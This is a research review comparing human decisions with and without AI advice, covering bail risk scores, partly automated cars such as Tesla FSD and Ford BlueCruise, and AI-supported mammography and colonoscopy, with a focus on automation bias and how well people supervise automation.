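The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated a range for how well the score would have done by itself. In 195 of the 943 cases that the judge decided unaided, the score recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond. The outcomes of these cases are known, so the researchers could count how often cash bail would have been unnecessary. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond. The outcomes under a signature bond are unknown for these cases, so the researchers allowed for the best and worst possibilities.

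Even with that uncertainty, the score alone would have led to many more needless demands for cash bail than the judge alone. The judge alone was clearly preferable if a needless demand is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, it is unclear which was better. The score alone was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. The language model Llama 3, given the same information about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge.

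The judge did about as well with the score as without it, and probably better than the score alone. The weaker advice did no measurable harm, as one would expect if the judge mostly ignored it when it was wrong. But a closer look at the overrides did not show that the judge was especially good at choosing which recommendations to reject. The analysis also covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

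A similar trial in Utah shows how much the results depend on the definition of a good decision. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the risk score, while the Wisconsin judges were more lenient than the same score. In 52.7% of the cases where the Utah judges did not see the score, they demanded cash although the score recommended release. That share fell to 46.1% when they saw the score.

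Whether this was an improvement depends on how one weighs the harm of cash bail against that of new crime. If cash bail counts as a serious harm, the judges did better with the score. Under other weightings, the comparison was unclear or favoured judges without it. Imai and colleagues also assumed that their data captured everything that influenced the judges' decisions, which is a stronger assumption than the Wisconsin study made. It is plausible because they had the police statements and other papers that the judges saw.

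### Judges who override the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges. It analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city on the American east coast, where every judge saw a locally developed risk score. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

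To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Some of those people were in jail, so no one knew what they would have done if released. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used those judges' results to estimate what would happen if everyone below that score went free.

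By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

Of the defendants judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everybody. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have missed court or been arrested again. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, though, so it is not certain that judges detained safer people than they released. The finding that judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer, and it held under different estimation methods and definitions of misconduct.

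The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They overrode the algorithm no less often than the other judges and were no more experienced. The less skilled judges became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

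This is strong evidence that most judges working with a score did worse than the score alone would have. It can't show whether they did worse than judges without a score, because there were none to compare them with. It also doesn't contradict the Wisconsin result as directly as it seems to. The score did worse than the judge there mainly because its recommendations were too harsh, and Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness before comparing judges with the algorithm. An algorithm can be good at ranking people by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them.

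Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may expect less blame if a release goes wrong after an official recommendation, much as in the model by Lagziel and Tsodikovich. Someone who follows advice to avoid blame will not necessarily follow it more when it becomes more accurate, which makes a reversal harder to predict from reliability alone.

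### Reliability and ease of checking

The AI's reliability differs between these studies, but so does the chance of discovering an error before it does harm.

| Study | Scored alone as well as together? | How a user can check the AI's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Schwarcz | Person and AI | By knowing the law or working through the question | Average student with AI below the best-prompted AI |
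| Choi and colleagues | Person only | By reading and researching the draft | Faster work, little change in quality |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Person only | By reading the draft and any sources | Better and more productive work |
| Worledge and colleagues | Person and AI | By reading a highlighted passage | Better than the person; about level with the AI or slightly better |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Person, and AI as a range | Not possible at the time | About level with the person |
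| Angelova and colleagues | AI only, estimated | Not possible at the time | Usually worse than the AI |

The best result came where checking was easiest, but the studies also differ in their participants, type of AI and measure of success, so the table doesn't prove that ease of checking was the cause. None of the studies tested this directly by independently varying how easily people could check the AI's answers and how reliable the AI was.

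Such a test might find that a court that makes errors quicker to check still has a middle band, but a less harmful one. In the economic model by Athey and colleagues, halving the effort of checking has the same effect as doubling the stakes. Either change moves the dip in results to a higher level of reliability, where fewer cases go wrong.

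## Partly automated cars: driver attention and crash records

A driver who doubts a self-steering car has a few seconds at most and nothing to highlight what to check, whereas a clerk who doubts an AI's finding in a debt case can open the file and read the page. Driving such a car may be the most common way ordinary people supervise an AI. In 2023, more than half of new car models in the United States offered a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches, according to Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024).

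### Who has to watch the road

The middle levels of driving automation differ mainly in who watches the road and who deals with a failure.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, at all times | The driver, often with no warning |
| 3 | The car | The driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | The car | The car, within a set area and set conditions |

Level 2 is the clearest example in wide use of a person supervising automation. The car may fail without warning, so the driver has to notice the failure as well as correct it. At Level 3 the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over, which works only if the car detects the problem. At Level 4 the car has to bring itself to a safe stop.

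In Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, the company classes its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, as Level 2.

### Looking without reacting

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The drivers supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid.

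Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into an obstacle while looking at it, even though they had also been told explicitly what the system could not do. With so few drivers, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had seen the obstacle but had not understood that they needed to act.

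This resembles automation bias, because the evidence was in front of the driver. It differs from the inattention in the cockpit experiments, where people missed faults on the gauges while they had other work to do. It also means that a camera checking where someone is looking cannot confirm that they are ready to brake. But each driver met only one such obstacle, and the 28% figure does not show how many would have hit it while driving by hand.

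Steering may help drivers react. Drivers who steer use their gaze to guide their hands, and automatic steering breaks this link, according to the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. The study cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people with automatic steering looked further ahead but drove less steadily after they took back control.

Drivers can miss automation failures even when failures are frequent. This is a reason to doubt that frequent failures always keep people alert enough, as the middle-band hypothesis assumes. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 people, in which drivers had to step in about once every three minutes. They reacted quickly to a crossing pedestrian, a stop sign or a braking car ahead.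 But they often failed to react when the automation failed while the car was moving slowly, for example when it slowed the car for a red light and then switched off just before the junction.

### A month with the system

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed drivers for a month, whereas test-track drivers have half an hour to get used to a car.

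IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study of Volvo's Level 2 system, in which drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month as at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two further studies. In one, 29 people each borrowed a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which did a lot of highway driving, was distracted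 more than 30% of the time throughout the month.

The other study gave 14 people a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's older and simpler Level 2 system. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

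Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel, so the fall in escalated warnings did not mean they were paying more attention. Around the time of the warnings, they looked away more, did other things more, and had both hands off the wheel more often.

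These studies are small, and one Tesla driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the system locked a driver out for not responding to warnings. They also measured attention rather than crashes, and looking away on an empty, straight road may add little risk. Still, results from two makes of car and two ways of measuring attention suggest that drivers supervise the system less closely as they gain experience with it.

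### Cameras that watch the driver

Newer systems use a camera to check where the driver is looking, and some, including Ford's BlueCruise, then allow hands-free driving. BlueCruise was involved in two fatal crashes in 2024, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined together. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the system contributed to both. Its investigators found that the driver-monitoring system missed glances away from the road and could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object blocking the view of it, such as a phone.

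Tesla reports much more favourable figures. It says that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America came within seven seconds after an attention warning, and takes this as a sign that drivers stay attentive. It also reports 67% fewer signs of fatigue on highways with FSD than in manually driven Teslas. But the monitor gives warnings only for the lapses it detects. If Tesla's cameras have blind spots like Ford's, the 2.5% figure is low partly because the cameras miss some lapses. Tesla also reports that more than 90% of drivers in Europe checked a mirror, window or screen before a lane change, but this figure comes from its own engineering cars, whose drivers are hardly typical owners.

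Drivers also get conflicting messages about how much attention they need to pay. Reuters (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders the company was almost comfortable letting people text while using FSD. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed it and still called for active supervision on its website.

The automation can instead use the same camera to monitor a person who does the driving. In a simulator study with 91 participants, de Winter and co-workers compared supervised automation with designs in which the car took control only when an eye-tracker detected that the driver was distracted. *To automate or not to automate* recommends the same general approach, using a car's sensors to inform drivers or back them up while leaving them in control. Automatic emergency braking already works this way, and its crash record is much easier to interpret than that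 of Level 2.

### What investigators found

The Ford crashes show that engineers can predict a failure that still surprises a driver. A cruise control that reacted to every distant stationary object would often brake unnecessarily. Ford therefore designed its system to ignore stationary objects when the car approaches them at 62 mph or more, according to *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

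In both fatal crashes, the car hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. Three people in or near the stopped vehicles died. The crashes resemble the test-track experiment. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly for moving traffic for months has good reason to expect it to slow for a stopped car too.

NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash, across several Ford systems. In many of the non-crash reports, owners said the car unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle until they braked hard or the emergency braking activated. Drivers therefore catch some of these failures, but these counts can't show what share they catch, because people who brake in time seldom write to a regulator and not all the reports were about this fault.

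In January 2025, NHTSA moved its investigation of 129,222 Ford Mustang Mach-E cars to a deeper stage, called an engineering analysis, partly to test how well drivers can respond when BlueCruise reaches its limits. In March 2026 NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, asked Ford to improve its monitoring of driver attention and asked regulators to set performance standards for Level 2 systems, since no federal ones exist. NTSB also objected that drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, which removes a backup when the driver is likely to be least alert.

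NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and the investigation led to a 2023 recall that strengthened the attention warnings. By May 2026, Reuters counted four open federal investigations of Autopilot and FSD, including one into whether that recall had done enough. Another concerns FSD in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility. It covers 3.2 million cars, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. NHTSA listed nine crashes and one death when it upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the agency was examining six more possible cases, as well as 58 incidents in a separate inquiry into traffic violations such as running red lights.

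Fog and glare hinder the driver as well as the cameras, so the system fails when the driver supervising it is least able to help.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths from heavily redacted federal records. Such records show that drivers sometimes fail to catch a fatal error, but not whether this happens more often than fatal errors in ordinary driving, because manufacturers have to report crashes to NHTSA but not how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained about this gap in a letter to the agency.

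### Crash rates beyond automatic braking

Nearly every car with a Level 2 system also has automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is close. To find out what Level 2 adds, researchers have to compare cars that have both with cars that have only the emergency braking.

Cicchino, who works at IIHS, did this with police-reported crashes in 17 states. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She looked only at crashes that Level 2 might prevent, in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. Her comparisons accounted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

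In the Nissans, automatic braking alone was associated with 49% fewer rear-end crashes on highways. The table shows the further difference in cars that also had Level 2, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For lane departures, the comparison is with cars that had only a system to nudge them back into the lane.

| Crash type | On highways | On roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
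| Rear-end, Nissan | 26% lower (45% lower to no difference) | 43% lower (59% to 20% lower) |
| Lane departure, Nissan | 25% lower (44% lower to no difference) | 31% lower (49% to 7% lower) |
| Lane departure, BMW | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

Nissans with the system did better on highways than those without it, but the difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use Level 2 and part of it usually does not work. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain at least some of the difference. Nissan sold the system as an option, so careful drivers may have been more likely to buy it. Better headlights may also have helped, since the difference in lane departures was larger in the dark.

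The study also does not prove that the system was useless. Cicchino knew the cars' total mileage but not how much of it was on highways. If owners with Level 2 did a larger share of their driving on highways, the method would understate any benefit there and exaggerate the difference on slow roads.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In analyses from 2021, Nissan Rogues with automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, with no further reduction for those that also had Level 2. BMWs with automatic braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, but adding Level 2 again brought no further reduction. A 2022 study of General Motors' Super Cruise, which Cicchino also cites, found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between cars with and without it. The head of IIHS (2024) compared partial automation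 to "power windows or heated seats", a convenience with no proven effect on safety.

These comparisons could also miss harm, because they show which cars had a system but not whether it was on. In one trial of Volvo's system, drivers used it for only 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. If drivers used a system for 20% of their highway miles and crashed 50% more often while it was on, their overall highway crash rate would rise by just 10%, which is well within the range for BMW. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against a large overall effect in either direction than against a moderate danger during use. They also cover early systems that needed constant help from the driver. The effort model would predict the worst results for a high-stakes task at much higher reliability, with thousands of miles between failures.

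### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla publishes crash rates for miles driven with FSD on. In early 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives a slightly earlier set of Tesla's figures, which includes two comparisons.

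| Who is driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| A driver supervising FSD | 5.1 million |
| A person driving a Tesla by hand, with active safety features | 2.3 million |
| The average US driver | 699,000 |

Tesla has used the sevenfold gap between the top and bottom rows to promote FSD. But the middle row shows that Teslas driven by hand already go more than three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle. That leaves a factor of about 2.2 that FSD could account for.

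Part of the gap with the average driver comes from counting different events. Tesla's major collisions are mostly ones severe enough to set off an airbag, while its national figure counts crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of them too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla says it chose the federal data closest in severity to its own, but the same data also identify crashes in which an airbag went off. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, used them to check an earlier Tesla claim for Reuters, a tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold.

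Vehicle age accounts for some of the rest. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have more safety features. Road type matters even more. Interstate highways carry 26% of American traffic but have only 10% of the crashes, so a system used only on interstates would still go 2.6 times as far between crashes as average driving even if it had no effect on safety. When Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's older Autopilot figures for freeway driving, the gap in crash rates between driving with and without Autopilot narrowed.

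The comparison with hand-driven Teslas avoids most of these problems, since the cars and the crash threshold are the same. Tesla also reports this comparison by road type. With FSD, major collisions were 69% less frequent on main urban and rural roads (arterials), 50% less frequent on smaller connecting roads and 40% less frequent on local streets. This is the best published evidence that a Level 2 system makes driving safer.

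Tesla's comparison is still between different moments of driving. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and they may take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, which then counts as driving by hand. Tesla acknowledges that it has not adjusted for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its figures are not causal estimates. People who use FSD may also differ from other Tesla owners. To check for this, as in the check on slow roads, Tesla could compare how often regular FSD users and other owners crash when both are driving by hand.

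Handovers also complicate the crash count. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the previous five seconds, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a bad situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. Senator Markey's office pointed out that severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. This should affect manually driven Teslas too, so it is a stronger objection to the comparison with national data than to the comparison with those cars. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismissed Tesla's report as "marketing puffery". That is fair to the report's headline claim but too harsh on its road-by-road comparison.

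### Cars with nobody to supervise

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* in November 2026. Waymo's methods are sounder than Tesla's. According to Reuters, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods they travel through, and publishes with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals.

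That supports the upper end of the middle-band picture, in which a good enough machine does better than people, but it does not show what happens when a company removes the supervisor from a given car. Waymo's taxis and Tesla's private cars differ in sensors, software and where they may drive, and Waymo maps each city in detail before starting service there. Waymo's comparison group is also people driving ordinary cars, not people supervising Waymo's cars. A fair test would run the same software on the same streets and randomly assign supervisors to some of the cars.

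A human supervisor might still help a car that drives more safely than people do. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept running on city streets. A human driver would probably have understood the patrol cars at once. The mistakes these cars still make may be in situations that people handle easily, which would make a supervisor more useful than the low crash rate suggests, provided the supervisor is still paying attention.

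Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin put employees in the front passenger seat of some cars as safety monitors. Other staff watched remotely and could also take control. According to Fortune (2026), the cars had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. This rate is hard to compare with the one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD, because the Austin figure is not limited to major collisions, the cars worked in a city, and 14 crashes give only a rough rate. The monitors did not prevent every crash, but without a count of the crashes they did prevent, we can't tell how well they did the job.

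Comparing the service before and after monitors leave would not settle the question either, because a company will presumably remove them first where the cars perform best. Tesla has since gone further with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and entered commercial use in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### How good the driver has to be

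The supervision equation gives the number of failures a Level 2 driver must catch to be as safe as someone driving by hand. The calculation below is only an illustration, because its inputs are rough and come from different sources. The Tesla owner who wrote about growing complacent estimated a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions. The calculation uses 2,000 miles for that distance and 2.3 million miles between major collisions for driving by hand.

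If every missed failure caused a major collision, the driver could miss only one failure in 1,150. Many missed failures would cause no harm or only a scrape, so the actual limit depends on how often they cause a major collision.

| Missed failures that cause a major collision | Catch rate needed to match driving by hand | Catch rate implied by Tesla's record with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.91% | 99.96% |
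| 1 in 10 | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 62% |

The last column uses one major collision every 5.3 million miles and assumes that each one followed a missed failure. It is higher than the middle column only because Tesla reports fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than without it, so it adds no evidence that FSD is safer. For comparison, at most 72% of the test-track drivers avoided the obstacle. If drivers on the road caught 72% of FSD's failures, their major collision rate would be as low as when driving by hand only if no more than about one in 320 missed failures caused a major collision. Real failures may be easier to catch than the one staged on the test track, or less dangerous to miss.

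The same figures suggest that a supervised Tesla is much safer than an unsupervised one with the same software. If one critical intervention in 100 prevents a major collision, the car alone would have a major collision every 200,000 miles, compared with every 5.3 million miles with a driver. The car alone would match the supervised record only if fewer than one critical intervention in 2,650 prevented a major collision. People who labelled Tesla's training videos told Reuters of clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised a pedestrian. Needless interventions could cancel this benefit only if they caused a great many crashes, and none of the crash studies suggests that they do. At present, a driver supervising a Level 2 system is therefore very unlikely to do worse than the system would alone.

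It is less certain whether Level 2 is worse than driving by hand. Drivers clearly become less attentive, and some people have died because neither the driver nor the car braked. But none of the crash comparisons described here shows a higher crash rate with Level 2. The best-supported conclusion about the early Nissan, BMW and General Motors systems is that they were no safer than driving by hand with automatic emergency braking. People used these systems so little that the comparisons could have missed some danger during use.

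The same objection is weaker for FSD, because Tesla counts the miles driven with the system on. Tesla reports a 40% to 69% advantage for FSD. If FSD were much worse than driving by hand, drivers would have to be using it at moments easy enough to hide that harm and also produce the reported advantage. That is possible, but only if some moments are very much easier than others on the same type of road. A modest benefit, or none, is more plausible than serious harm. This conclusion applies to the average over all drivers and is little evidence about someone who has stopped watching altogether.

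There is little evidence on whether FSD has had a reversal. Tesla reports that FSD's results on non-highway roads improved from year to year. If the software became more reliable over the same period, a reversal would have made those results worse. But a former employee told Reuters that the distance between interventions went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Tesla could check by comparing collisions and interventions across versions, on the same types of road and with the same drivers, but it keeps the underlying crash data secret.

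## Results from hospitals and courts where AI is in use

Hospitals and courts publish far more about how people work with AI than Tesla does about its crashes. Their records cover real patients and clients, and staff who work under ordinary time pressure and have had time to form habits. But they rarely include cases the AI decided alone, so they can seldom show whether people using AI did worse than the AI would have by itself.

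### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the unmarked images.

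The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with later figures from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
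|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In a mammography screening trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, could be due to chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, which meets the trial's aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

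Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. This comparison probably overstates the AI's benefit. Each percentage is a share of all cancers known two years later, and the AI group had more known cancers (420 against 355), although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally healthy. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. So without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Finding such cancers early can save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

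The trial had no AI-alone group, but we can roughly estimate from the scores how the AI would have done. If it had recalled all 3,800 women with a score of 10, at least 3,380 of the recalls would have been false alarms, more than four times as many as with radiologists. Radiologists were supposed to recall the 655 women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. A stricter cut-off would have reduced the AI's false alarms but missed more cancers.

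### Does the arrangement explain the gain?

The reader experiments with chest X-rays and three-dimensional mammograms found no average gain from AI. Unlike those experiments, MASAI used AI to divide up the work as well as to advise, so it is worth estimating how much the division alone could have achieved.

A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that a second reader detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Two radiologists would still read those examinations. If the cancers that only a second reader finds get similar scores, having one radiologist read the other examinations would miss about 13% of those 0.44 cancers, or 0.06 per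 1,000 women.

The sorting therefore explains how the trial saved so much work with almost no loss in detection. But sorting alone would have given a detection rate of about 4.9 per 1,000, not 6.4. The additional detections must come from radiologists reading the images differently.

The AI's marks and scores may have helped the radiologists as advice. Sorting the examinations by risk may also have kept them more alert by concentrating the cancers. If 87% of the cancers in the AI group had a score of 10, a radiologist reading those examinations would have seen one cancer in every 13, compared with one in about 160 in an unsorted pile. Among lower scores, the rate would have been about one in 1,100. People are poor at watching for rare events, but a radiologist who relaxed over the low-risk pile had few cancers to miss. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious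 of high-risk examinations and less suspicious of the others.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's results when they first read the images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a much smaller gain than in MASAI. This suggests that seeing the AI's advice helped, whereas the chest X-ray experiment favoured keeping most readings separate. But the two Swedish studies used different software, and neither randomly assigned radiologists to different ways of using the same AI.

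The reader experiments also differed from MASAI in their tasks and tools. The chest X-ray AI often gave uncertain predictions about several kinds of finding, while the mammogram AI looked for one disease and marked places for radiologists to inspect. Radiologists in MASAI also had many months of practice and learned what happened to the women they recalled.

Radiologists using AI showed no sign of getting worse as the trial went on. In the trial's first report, on about 80,000 women, radiologists had found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 cancers among the last 26,000 women, or 7.2 and 4.6 per 1,000 women in each group. Late registrations may have inflated the later numbers, and the wider gap could be due to chance, but growing complacency should have narrowed it.

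### Safety nets and shortcuts in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use AI. The software labelled 57% of examinations "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which highlighted the suspicious area and prompted radiologists to look again if they had judged the examination harmless.

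After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when using AI. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI software to get through the examinations labelled normal quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest. That left more of the likely cancers in the group without AI. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0.

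Data on the safety-net alerts also support the adjusted result. Radiologists in the AI group changed their minds after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0, though the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

Radiologists may have missed around 16 cancers because they trusted the "normal" label. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with no label. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 "normal" examinations in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the other group. At the other group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group.

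That estimate is uncertain because radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, and the difference is only slightly larger than chance could explain. It also covers only cancers that somebody found. But it shows how a system can do better overall even if some complacency remains, since the safety net led to far more diagnoses than radiologists seem to have missed because of the normal labels. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher with AI if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal.

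### When the human baseline moves

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

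| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

If the doctors had lost skill, that would have lowered the baseline for measuring AI's benefit, which is their performance without it. In the later period, the same doctors seem to have done 2.9 points better with AI than without it. They did 3.1 points worse with AI than they had earlier, although that difference could be chance. A randomised trial in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI makes only the first comparison, so it could find a benefit from AI even if the doctors had performed better before they ever used it.

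The drop could have causes other than loss of skill. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists, so the patients may have been different. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may also have worked faster. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment can't account for hurried work, and the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

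The decline was also concentrated among a few doctors. It was 15.1 points for the five women, who started at a high rate of 37.5%, and 2.9 points for the 14 men, which could be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most for preventing cancer, did not change.

Budzyń and colleagues dismiss other changes over time as an explanation, partly because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly shift in a few months. By the same reasoning, a real loss of skill is unlikely. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without AI, and they could presumably correct that much faster than they could regain lost skill.

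A letter by Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggests that doctors shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. This shift would be harmless only if they could still find growths when the AI was off or wrong. In the published exchange, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

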